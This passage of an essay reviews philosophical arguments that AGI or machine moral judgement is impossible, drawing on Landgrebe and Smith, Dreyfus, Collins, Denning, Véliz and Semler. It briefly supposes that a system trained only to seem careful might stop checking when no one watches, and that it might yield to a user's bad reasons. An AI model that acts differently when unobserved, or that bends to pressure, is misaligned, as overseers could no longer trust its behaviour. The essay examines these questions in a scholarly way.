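The left side is the average for one case followed over a very long time, and the right side is the average over all possible cases. In an idealised bottle of still water, one molecule drifts everywhere and over time spends equal periods in equal volumes. A snapshot of all the molecules shows the same even spread, so the two averages are equal. In a non-ergodic process, the average for one case either never settles or can settle on a different value from the average over all cases.

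Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5 per cent a round. Now suppose four people each start with £100 and play two rounds, and that between them they get each of the four possible sequences of results. One wins twice and has £225. Two win once and lose once, in either order, and have £90. One loses twice and has £36. The average is £110.25, exactly what two gains of 5 per cent would give, but three of the four have lost money.

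A single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, so the typical factor per round is the geometric mean:

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

That is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After a hundred rounds, the average wealth of all possible players is about £13,150, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52p. Only about 14 per cent of players end with more than they started with. A few enormous fortunes raise the average, and someone who decided to play because of that average would almost certainly be ruined eventually.

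### From the gamble to machine learning

During training, a developer can measure a model's average error only on the examples available:

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the model, *y*ᵢ is the right answer for input *x*ᵢ, and *ℓ* measures how wrong the model's answer is. Users care about *R*(*f*), the model's expected error on cases it receives after training. Statistical theory links training error to *R*(*f*) only if the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the later distribution always differs from the earlier one and low training error does not guarantee low error later.

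They are right that the guarantee depends on the distribution staying the same, and that in human affairs it often changes. A model trained on hospice records from before a new painkiller came into use might give bad advice afterwards. But a process can be non-ergodic without its distribution changing. Suppose each patient has a steady resting heart rate that differs from patient to patient. One patient's average over a year might be 55 beats a minute when the average over all patients is 70, so the process is non-ergodic. A model could still learn from other patients' records that a patient's previous readings are the best guide to the next one, and it would work just as well on new patients from the same population.

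Peters's gamble is not hard to model either. The factors 1.5 and 0.6 and their probabilities are the same in every round, so anyone who watched for a while could work them out and advise people not to play. The gambler who trusts the average of 1.05 has good data but uses the wrong average. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack such recurrent patterns. But their argument then depends on real complex systems having too few patterns to learn from, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish.

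Losing a guarantee also doesn't mean that a model will fail. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests on continually renewed material would show that models cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Read literally, this is already false, since almost any long question from a user is a new sequence of tokens. A fairer reading is that models will fail when the underlying situation is new. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against that too, though only for games with fixed rules.

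### Difficult or impossible

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility in their book without proving it. They compare their thesis with Turing's result about whether programs stop, but they offer nothing like his proof. Rapaport notes that "complex systems cannot be modelled" could mean either that mathematicians know of no way to model them or that there could never be a way. He thinks the book supports the first claim but asserts the second. For example, Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open types that nobody has thought of yet.

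Landgrebe and Smith considered new kinds of mathematics. They wrote that the advance needed would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and cited the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport points out that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus. Landgrebe and Smith also compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which well-established laws of physics forbid, but no known law forbids AGI.

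Their October 2026 paper does not close this gap. It still describes AGI as mathematically impossible, but it defends the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models that AGI would need. They may be right that no one will ever obtain such models, since an obstacle can be permanent without being logical. Unlike Turing's theorem, though, that claim is a prediction about what people can discover, so new discoveries could count against it.

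Rapaport also thinks the book sets the standard too high. According to the book, "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that takes over complex tasks from people. It holds self-driving cars to the reliability of mathematical proof, which no human driver provides. Rapaport would ask instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do, even if some are of new kinds. The book's examples of machine failure include answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question and missing a pun, but people do both too. If the question is whether machines can match people, a machine that made as many mistakes as people, and no worse ones, would be good enough.

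Landgrebe and Smith argue that a partial model will not do because intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working. They point out that intoxication or a neurological disease can damage a person's thinking by disturbing only part of the brain. This shows that human brains depend on many of their parts, but not that a different kind of system would need the same ones. A broken wing stops a bird from flying, for example, but an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

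Rapaport is less persuasive when he suggests that partial models are enough because people use them too. People's partial models mostly leave out the right things, and nobody knows how to make a machine do that reliably. He concedes part of this when he says that Landgrebe and Smith show, at best, that statistical learning by neural networks will not produce AGI on its own. He would add methods for reasoning, planning and revising beliefs. He therefore agrees with the researchers who think human-level AI needs new methods, and he does not think it impossible.

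### Whether the argument rules out people too

A person's past is also a finite sample from a non-ergodic world. The nurse has met a few hundred dying patients, and tonight's patient differs from all of them. Her skill still seems to come from that experience, which would be worthless if learning from the past could not prepare anyone for a different future.

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to cope with such a world unprepared. That is hard to accept, since evolution, childhood and nursing school all prepare a nurse for her work. They could mean that she can handle a case for which nothing *specific* prepared her, which is true. But as materialists they must think that some physical process in her brain makes this possible, and the mathematics of ergodicity gives no reason why a machine could not have a process that does the same.

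They might answer that her brain is not minimising an average error over a fixed set of examples. That may be true, but it would be a reason to doubt present methods and look for other ways for machines to learn, not a proof about all machines.

According to the paper, the new edition of their book makes a different argument, which does not depend on ergodicity. It concerns practical intelligence, which works unconsciously and, they believe, guides most of what people do. They claim that no relevant training data for it could ever exist. An example would be the nurse's feel for how firmly to hold a frightened man's arm. Whether a machine could acquire it depends on whether people can learn such things only by having a body and growing up among others.

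## The argument that intelligence needs a body and an upbringing

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, argued for more than forty years that computers could not acquire human intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture. In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute where researchers developed some of the first AI programs, hired him as a consultant. Fjelland (2020) recounts in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* that the leaders of RAND's AI project called his report nonsense and opposed publishing it. The report later became the most requested in RAND's history.

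### Skill without rules

Dreyfus attacked the old assumption that anyone who understands something must have a theory of it. The philosopher Leibniz admitted that tradespeople's most important skills were unwritten, but he thought someone could write them down, since practice was "at bottom just another theory". Rule-based AI depended on being able to write such skills down.

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which Hubert Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart in 1988, suggests that common sense may be know-how, or "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases". Children who play with liquids and solids every day for years learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them. They may do this without forming a theory of how liquids behave, and there may be no theory to find at that everyday level.

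Polanyi made a similar point about cycling. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and so stays upright by riding in a series of small curves. For a given angle of imbalance,

*κ* ∝ 1/*v*²

where *κ* is the sharpness of the curve and *v* is the speed. At twice the speed, the curve should be a quarter as sharp. Very few cyclists know this, and it wouldn't help them to ride better.

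According to the Dreyfus brothers, beginners follow explicit rules and experts mostly don't. Experts who try to explain what they do usually fall back on the sort of rules they followed as beginners. An expert system, a program that engineers build from experts' stated rules, would therefore miss the skill that makes someone an expert.

### What matters in a situation

A program with a complete list of facts would still have to work out which of them mattered. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, proposed giving programs "frames", which describe typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, and list the facts that normally matter in them. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objected that the program must first recognise that the situation is a birthday party. If it needs another frame to recognise the situation, it needs a further frame to choose that one, and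 so on without end.

Dreyfus argued that only a being with needs, a particular kind of body and a culture can see what is relevant in a situation. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey, past results and competitors. But the horse might also be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. People can see that such things matter when they come across them, though no list could include them all. Dreyfus thought this ability would seem magical if people had to search a store of facts, and concluded that they don't. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom, but when the room gets too warm she notices the windows, because she is hot and has opened windows before.

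The brothers knew that neural networks learn without stated rules, but they doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns. After 2, 4, 8, most people expect 16 because the numbers double, but the formula *n*² − *n* + 2 also gives 2, 4, 8, and then 14. A network that answers 14 has generalised, but not as most people would. Designers can rule out such answers in advance, but then the network relies on the designers' common sense. The brothers thought that to generalise like a person in every context, a network would have to share people's needs, desires and emotions and have a humanlike body that can be injured.

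This is a much better argument against language models than the one about rules. But developers have partly got around it by training models on the writing of people who find 16 obvious, so the models tend to answer 16 too. The models learn those people's sense of what is relevant without having the needs that produced it. It is less clear how well this works in situations that nobody has written about.

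Dreyfus did not think the problem was insoluble in principle. He admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits recognise smells, in which learning one new smell shifts the brain's patterns for all the others, so the rabbit never has to look up which stored facts have changed. But he thought programmers would also have to model a body very like a human one, with human pleasures, pains and cultural background. He predicted that engineers would not achieve this, saying such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". In *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, Selinger (2008) also denies that Dreyfus's philosophy of the body was a criticism of every possible form of AI.

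### Computers "are not in the world"

Ragnar Fjelland, of the University of Bergen, makes the stronger claim that AGI is impossible in principle. He accepts that neural networks can handle some tacit knowledge. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to judge positions that expert players could often describe only as having "good shape". But he argues that this knowledge belongs to an idealised world quite different from the one people live in. He thinks learning from data does not solve this problem, because people select the data and computers "are not in the world".

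One of his reasons concerns causes. In Victorian London, households that got their water from one company had 315 cholera deaths per 10,000, while those with another company had 37. The doctor John Snow suspected the water, but figures like these show only a correlation. Fjelland says computers can't test such a suspicion, because they cannot intervene in the world. That was a reasonable description of most AI programs in 2020, but GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying things, and nothing prevents engineers from connecting a model to a real valve. (Fjelland also describes a conversation with Mitsuku, a chatbot that couldn't explain why it had called his question dumb. That says little about today's language models.)

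Fjelland borrows another example from the writer Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist treats prisoners in the Buchenwald concentration camp. The patients have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of people who want to hurt them, and they all get worse despite the psychiatrist's hard work. Knowing where they are explains their condition better than any amount of information about their brain chemistry would.

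The example shows how much context matters, but a single sentence supplies the missing context, and a machine could receive it as easily as a reader can. Fjelland would say the reader also knows what fear is. He admits that few people can fully put themselves in a prisoner's place, but thinks people can partly understand it because they too live in the world.

Fjelland concludes that computers will never acquire humanlike intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. Even if he is right, AGI is not thereby impossible in principle. Engineers would have to build a machine that does these things, and Fjelland gives no separate proof that a machine could never grow up among people.

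### Denning and the Cyc project

The computer scientist Peter Denning locates the obstacle in computation itself. Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, argues that computers can work only with data and instructions that people have encoded in a physical form, and that tacit knowledge resists encoding. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of the book, lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he thinks "elude machine learning":

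- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and the environment
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning's main evidence about common sense is Cyc, the project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write it down. Lenat (1995) gave sample entries: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. After 40 years Cyc had 25 million entries, but Denning says even these did not give expert systems enough common sense to be real experts. Denning concludes that people cannot state much of what makes them experts.

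Cyc is good evidence that writing common sense down by hand is a poor way to give it to a machine. It is weaker evidence that people can't put this knowledge into words, since 25 million entries may have been too few. It shows even less about whether a machine could learn common sense from examples, because Cyc's builders did not set out to teach it that way.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

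The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he traces his interest to a study he published in 1974 of how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. Much of what they had to learn from one another was *relational* tacit knowledge, which people could put into words if they made the effort. They may leave it unstated because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the other person needs to know.

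*Somatic* tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins argues in *The New Orthodoxy* that the only reason people can't balance by following instructions is that their brains are too slow. On an asteroid where gravity was so weak that the bicycle fell very slowly, they could ride by following written rules, as they do when assembling flat-pack furniture. Engineers have already built a machine that balances a bicycle.

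Cycling in traffic also requires *collective* tacit knowledge, which people learn by living in the community that holds it. Cyclists in China need to behave differently from cyclists in America. Greeting someone requires this kind of knowledge too. If Collins called his beloved "you bastard" after a long absence, she would probably hear it as a declaration of love, but a stranger would not. Rules for choosing a greeting would need further rules about when to apply them, and these would need more rules in turn.

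Most activities involve more than one kind of knowledge. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge, the only kind he regards as a deep barrier to machines. His claim about this barrier is more cautious than Fjelland's, because he says only that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee" and allows that some genius might explain social life tomorrow.

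Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, not that a group has knowledge beyond what its members have. If Turner is right, a cyclist in Beijing has learned habits from thousands of encounters with other road users, and a machine with enough encounters might learn them too.

Language models make the collective kind look less out of reach. Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, describes them as statistical models of human language on the web, and contrasts this with the older idea of AI as a copy of an individual mind. Text from millions of people seems a promising source of what a society knows, but some of that knowledge is never published. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, compare how models gather data with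 how scientists build knowledge. They discuss a 2014 study in which physicists explained how they chose to ignore a "fringe science" paper about gravitational waves. Scientists seldom publish their reasons for ignoring a paper, so a model that had read only the published literature might take it more seriously than they did.

### From "cannot be stated" to "cannot be learned"

Denning's argument about encoding conflates two meanings of "encode". Nobody can encode a violinist's skill as instructions that would make a beginner play well, but people can encode a recording of her playing or measurements of her finger and bow movements. Training on such examples produces weights, which are also physically encoded, though no one can read them as instructions. Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge was recognising a face, which ordinary phones can now do.

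So a machine can sometimes learn what people cannot state, if its examples carry traces of that knowledge, even unintentionally. Lenat thought his sample entries were unlikely to appear even in children's encyclopedias, because authors assume that readers already know such things. But characters in stories nearly always wake up before they eat breakfast, and a network that learns to predict stories can pick up that regularity without ever seeing it stated. Some unwritten rules also get written down eventually. Schuering and Schmid's *What Can Computers Do Now?* gives the example of not checking one's phone during a job interview, a rule that must now appear in a great deal of careers advice.

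Denning accepts that neural networks will form a kind of tacit knowledge. "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs," he writes. But if a network can have knowledge that no one can put into words, the need to encode data does not keep tacit knowledge out of machines. Denning could still reply that their tacit knowledge is unlike ours, and he may be right. That would be a reason to doubt that machines know things the way people do, but it wouldn't show that they can't do the same tasks.

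Data on touch may still be scarce. A hospice nurse has felt thousands of patients' arms stiffen, but nobody recorded how hard her fingers pressed. Only experiments can show whether a robot with sensors could learn her grip.

### Hawking, Madeleine and the alien

Chen and colleagues used Stephen Hawking and the alien known only by radio to argue that intelligence doesn't need a body. Dreyfus's defenders can answer that both have lived in a world. Hawking grew up walking about, and after he became ill he still got hungry and tired and lived among family and colleagues. The alien presumably has a life of its own too. The examples show that people can recognise intelligence without seeing anyone move, and that someone can lose most bodily abilities and keep their intelligence, but they don't show that intelligence could develop in something that never had a body.

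A woman called Madeleine is a harder case for Dreyfus. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described her as blind from birth and severely disabled, yet she spoke fluently. Collins cites her to support his view that a person can learn a community's language with a minimal body, perhaps little more than a brain, a larynx and ears. In versions of the imitation game that he ran, questioners could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, because the colour-blind had spent their lives hearing others talk about colour. After years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins himself passed as one when physicists questioned him.

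Collins concludes that Dreyfus cared too much about bodies and too little about society. He points out that rabbits have bodies and needs but no language or culture, and that dogs grow up in human families without adopting cultural practices such as vegetarianism. Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test without some means of "embedding it in lived social life". GPT-4.5 has since passed for human in five-minute conversations. The prediction now looks less safe, though Collins could reasonably say that a harder test would have exposed the machine.

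His experiments also have a limit. Colour-blind people see nearly everything else, and Madeleine could presumably feel hunger and pain and had people who talked to her and looked after her. These cases show that people can manage with much less of a body than one might expect, but a language model has no body.

A variation on the alien example tests the argument better. Suppose people had discussed physics and grief with the alien for years, then learned that it was a machine that had never lived anywhere or grown up with anyone. Few would conclude that it had never understood physics, but many more would doubt that it had understood grief. So a body and an upbringing may matter a great deal for some human abilities and very little for others.

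### What remains of the argument

Without the claim about encoding, the argument is about caring, having something at stake and belonging to a community. The nurse knows what pain is like, and she may lie awake over what she told the daughter. The family can hold her to her word because she lives by the same customs. A machine trained on perfect recordings of every nurse's hands might still lack all of this. Denning names care, understanding and respect as powers "that no machine can have".

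If doing what people do requires such caring, machines without it should fail in recognisable ways, especially in unfamiliar situations where no one has told them what matters. Tests could refute this claim by showing that such machines do not fail in those ways. Someone might instead hold that caring is part of what human intelligence *is*, so that a machine could do every task as well as the nurse and still lack something she has. Performance tests could not refute this view, and it is not an objection to AGI defined by what a system can do.

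Neither claim shows that a machine could never care. Engineers could build a robot that must keep itself charged, can be damaged, and spends years in a household that corrects it and comes to rely on it. Functionalists would say that a low battery could matter to this robot as hunger matters to a person. Biological theorists of consciousness would deny it. Aristotelians make a similar demand about ethics, because they think nobody can judge well without a good upbringing.

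## The argument that machines cannot judge morally

Aristotle observed that young people can be excellent mathematicians but hardly ever have practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. He thought this was because mathematics is abstract, while conduct concerns particular cases, which people come to know only through experience. Many who deny that machines can judge right and wrong apply the same contrast to computers.

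Some of these critics expect a machine to give bad answers to moral questions. Others think that even its good answers would not be judgements. Their argument depends on distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs by any process, while moral competence means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A hospice program that suggested the right words for the dying man's daughter would show moral performance. It would have moral competence only if it chose them because, for example, she was exhausted and might never forgive herself for missing his death. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats competence as a question that good performance does not settle.

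### Ethics without a rule book

Aristotle held that good judgement in law has to adapt a general rule to a case the lawmaker did not foresee. He compared it to the strip of lead that builders on the Greek island of Lesbos used to measure irregular stones, which bent to fit them. The philosopher John McDowell defended a modern version of the idea in 1979. He argued that however carefully people write down their view of how to live as a set of rules, applying the rules mechanically will in some cases strike them as wrong. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought a single principle lay behind all of morality, wrote that rules of conduct always need exceptions.

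Critics add that computers can only follow rules. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a programmer who wants an algorithm not to make people suffer, and so instructs it not to make them frown or cry. This would rule out vaccinating a child. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but other cases will come up, and the algorithm will still be following rules that stand in for morality.

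Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, made a broader argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. As Fjelland explains, Weizenbaum took computer power to be the ability to run algorithms very fast. He thought human reason also included practical wisdom and the ability to see the whole, and he considered neither algorithmic. He concluded that computers could not and should not replace human reason. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. This moral objection is separate from his claim about what computers can do, because someone could oppose letting a machine sentence people even if its sentences were fair.

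The argument about rules misdescribes language models, because developers train a model's moral responses on examples instead of building them from a list of rules. Developers may also give the model some written principles, but it has to interpret these, much as a nurse interprets her code of conduct. Groff and Symons (2023) base their study of whether an AI could be moral on Aristotle partly because his idea of full moral virtue "resists a straightforwardly algorithmic treatment". Training a network on millions of cases is hardly straightforward in that sense, and it is closer than rule-following to Aristotle's account of how people become wise, which depends on experience of particular cases.

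A critic can correctly reply that a trained network is still a program, which does fixed arithmetic on its weights. But McDowell meant rules that someone could read and apply in deciding what to do, and nobody can use billions of weights that way. Turing made the same distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, likewise answers that if the problem is codifiability, it lies in how people program machines.

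Véliz's worry about stand-ins is harder to dismiss, because networks learn stand-ins that nobody gave them, like the one that relied on rulers to identify malignant skin lesions. A network trained on people's moral verdicts might similarly learn that an act is wrong if the description uses harsh words, and do well until someone described a cruel act politely. People rely on signs too. The nurse cannot feel her patient's pain, so she goes by the stiffness of his arm. But she knows stiffness is only a sign, and she would look for another if he had a muscle disease. Experiments are needed to find out whether a machine can do this, and the lack of a complete rule book for ethics doesn't settle it.

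### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought computers lacked the commitment that judgement requires. He took up the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that they "don't give a damn". His 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts reckoning, the calculation and pattern-finding at which computers excel, with judgement, a dispassionate kind of thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation at hand. To judge, Smith argued, a system must distinguish the world from its own representation of it, and care when the two differ.

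Suppose the hospice's records have a box marked "family informed". A system that only reckons may find the box ticked and treat the matter as finished. The nurse wants the daughter to know how ill her father is, and goes back to her because a ticked box is no use if she misunderstood.

Smith meant a commitment to getting things right, including a readiness to find out that one is wrong. People often describe this as having a stake in the world, which can be misleading because "stake" can also suggest self-interest. Courts remove judges who have a personal stake in a case because self-interest makes their judgement worse.

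As with the claim that intelligence needs caring, people can test this one by asking what a machine without the commitment would do differently. It might trust ticked boxes, or stay confident when the records no longer match the patients. But if it checks on the daughter as often and as carefully as the nurse does, its lack of commitment does not limit what it can do.

Smith's defenders could say that no set of tests would be enough, because commitment matters most in situations that nobody thought to test. Someone who cares keeps looking when no one is checking, while a system trained to seem careful might not. Evidence of this difference would take months of unsupervised work to collect, but it would still be evidence about behaviour. Smith's own conclusion was also limited to particular methods, because he argued that neither deep learning nor any proposal then on offer would produce genuine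 intelligence.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines *moral* zombies, which give to charity, protect the vulnerable, insult and betray just as people do, but never feel sympathy, guilt or anything else. She argues that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are not either, for the same reason:

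1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. To act for a moral reason, it must value something, such as another person's relief from pain.
3. Nothing that is unable to feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. There is not enough evidence to think that algorithms can feel.
5. So there is no good reason to regard algorithms as moral agents.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it stops. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She writes that values are at most "items on a list" for an algorithm that feels nothing, perhaps with a weight attached to each.

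She also argues that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. That was a fair description of the software she had in mind, such as programs that target poor people with advertisements for low-quality colleges. It is less obviously true of language models, which often change an answer when a user gives a good reason, and sometimes when a user gives a bad one.

Semler replies by examining whether each capacity that moral agency seems to require depends on experience. Responding to reasons, for instance, involves noticing what matters morally, treating it as counting for or against an action, and changing one's decision when the reasons change. An agent dividing money between two people should decide differently if it learns that one of them stole from the other. None of this obviously requires feeling. An agent might also know that people in pain want it to stop,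 that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behavior, without knowing what pain is like.

Semler's account of understanding comes from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose it was wrong to tell the daughter that her father would certainly live until morning, because nobody knew that and she would rely on it to decide whether to go home. Someone who understands why it was wrong can follow this explanation and put it in their own words. They can work out from the reason that the act was wrong, and supply the reason when told only that the act was wrong. They can also do both for a similar but not identical case. Semler argues that these are reasoning abilities and that none requires consciousness. Requiring new cases matters because a system that had memorised other people's explanations could do the rest.

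Véliz thinks some sense of pleasure and pain is enough to sympathise with others, even without having felt exactly what they feel. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler objects that such limited experience cannot explain much of people's moral understanding. Nobody knows what an octopus's pain feels like, but many people understand why it would be wrong to hurt one. Similarly, ordinary sadness doesn't show anyone what depression is like.

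Examples can't easily settle whether moral understanding requires the ability to feel. People born without the ability to feel physical pain know that they shouldn't step on someone's foot, but they have felt fear and grief. Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. Véliz's opposing view is also hard to prove from examples. Every undisputed moral agent so far has been able to feel, but that doesn't show that feeling is necessary, since every one has also had a heartbeat and nobody thinks moral agency requires that.

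The thought experiment cannot show that machines will give worse answers than people, because a moral zombie by definition gives the same answers as a person. Véliz doubts that engineers will ever build a machine that behaves like a moral zombie, but she bases that doubt on a separate claim, that morality cannot be codified.

### Psychopaths and the role of emotion

Psychopathy is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether morality requires feeling. Véliz points out that psychopaths have general intelligence, sometimes a great deal of it, and can report what other people think is right. But they feel no guilt or remorse and have no moral convictions of their own. She agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents. If morality did not require feeling, one might expect intelligent psychopaths to be better moral agents than they are.

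Psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, though, so they do not show what would happen without sentience. Véliz accepts this and claims only that sentience is necessary for moral emotions, which may be necessary for agency. She adds that psychopaths with a higher pain tolerance tend to be more callous. This correlation fits her view but does not show that insensitivity to pain causes callousness.

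Researchers also disagree about what psychopaths lack. On one view, they cannot appreciate moral reasons at all. On another, they know what is wrong but don't care, so their judgement may be sound even though their motivation is at fault. Semler notes a third possibility, that psychopaths respond badly to all kinds of reasons because they have general trouble governing their own behaviour.

Philosophers often compare psychopaths with autistic people. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. In her account, psychopaths are good at the cognitive kind and poor at the affective kind, and autistic people are the other way round. Since autistic people can be good moral agents, she concludes that morality needs affective empathy. If she is right, machines without feelings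 lack something that morality needs. But her account is a crude generalisation about both groups, and psychopaths differ from other people in many ways besides affective empathy.

A psychopath is also a poor model for a machine. He harms people because he wants money, excitement or power, and sympathy does not hold him back. A machine without feelings would not have a psychopath's appetites either. It could still be dangerous because, as Véliz points out, intelligence does not guarantee good goals. But the danger would come from whatever goals training had given it.

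Emotion can make human judgement worse as well as better. Semler cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that robotic weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they would not act out of fear or frustration. A tired nurse who dreads the daughter's tears may find reasons to put off the conversation. Philosophers have also long disagreed about how far good judgement depends on feeling. Véliz follows Hume, who thought beliefs could not move anyone to act morally without some passion, but Kant thought people could do their duty because reason required it. Critics of machine judgement therefore cannot treat the importance of emotion in human morality as settled.

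### Acting for the right reasons

Aristotle noted that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or because someone else supplied it. To be a grammarian, they must produce it from their own knowledge of grammar. Similarly, he thought a good act shows virtue only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and has a settled character.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned a similar thought into an objection to autonomous weapons. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they were dissatisfied with earlier objections because most were contingent. The objection that robots cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, for example, would no longer apply if robots improved enough. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a discussion in the journal *Res Publica*, describes their alternative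 objection, which it disputes: even if the weapons made moral decisions as good as people's, deploying them would still be wrong because the weapons could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him to fight, which suggests that a soldier's reasons matter as well as his conduct. A soldier who killed the same people without being moved by any moral consideration would also be troubling, and Purves and his colleagues think a machine resembles that soldier.

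Part of the unease about the racist soldier surely comes from what he could do next. If his orders changed or nobody was watching, he might start killing civilians. A machine that reliably spared civilians would not carry that risk. Anyone still uneasy without that risk has an objection to handing over the decision itself, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations could outweigh it. For example, it might be right to use machines that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. The three philosophers also assume, for the sake of argument, that a machine could match people's decisions.

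Semler argues that a machine could act for moral reasons. A robot without consciousness would do so if it believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right, and helped because of this. Critics will object that the robot has no real beliefs or desires, only states that play the same part in producing its behaviour. Functionalists hold that beliefs and desires are nothing more than such states, so the disagreement is about what beliefs and desires are, not specifically about ethics.

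Researchers can investigate a more modest version of the question. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for a right act when the reasons they act on are the ones that make it right. A program might recommend gentle words because the daughter is exhausted, or because gentle answers usually get high ratings. Researchers could test this by changing her situation one detail at a time and checking whether the advice changes as it should. This would show which considerations the program was responding to, though not whether it valued anything.

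### Whose judgement it is

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that attempts to build ethics into machines wrongly treat ethics as a set of problems with answers that anyone could supply. BioEdge traces much of his view to the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who stressed emotion, expression and the role of a person's life history in their ethical authority.

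The nurse could ask any competent pharmacist what dose to give, but she can't hand over the question of what to tell the daughter in the same way. She might ask a colleague who had sat with many families, or who had lost her own father, and she would give the advice extra weight because of who gave it. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* explains that, for Sparrow, people with moral authority show wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness, and can stand behind what they say. In an earlier essay, *Can machines be people*, he connects serious moral claims with the ability to feel remorse and grief. A machine has no history like the colleague's, and Sparrow concludes that it could only imitate ethics.

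Sparrow is probably right about how people choose advisers. But an adviser's life history mainly gives people a reason to trust advice they can't fully check. If the program pointed out that the daughter had asked twice whether her father would know she was there, the nurse could see for herself that this mattered. The point would be just as true coming from a stranger. Life history matters more when the adviser can't explain the advice, which is common because so much moral judgement depends on tacit knowledge.

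### Learning right and wrong in a family

The sociologist Harry Collins has a different explanation of what machines lack. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he distinguishes three stages of socialisation. In primary socialisation, a small child learns a spoken language and basic moral concepts from its family. Secondary socialisation takes place at school, and the final stage in higher education or specialist work.

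Collins speculates that the moral sense begins with learning the names of things. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. If the parent sometimes called it a dog and sometimes the child's mother, the child could not learn to speak and might never learn that some statements are true and others false. He regards this sense of truth as the foundation of a moral compass. Families can supply it because they are small and consistent, and shut out most of what people outside them say.

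According to Collins, language models begin their equivalent of socialisation much later than children, most of the way through the school years, and they get it from the internet, where every opinion is available and extreme ones can attract large audiences. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books. One had the wrong title and date, one seemed not to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. He compared ChatGPT to a psychopath, but thought it was worse because it did not know what truth was.

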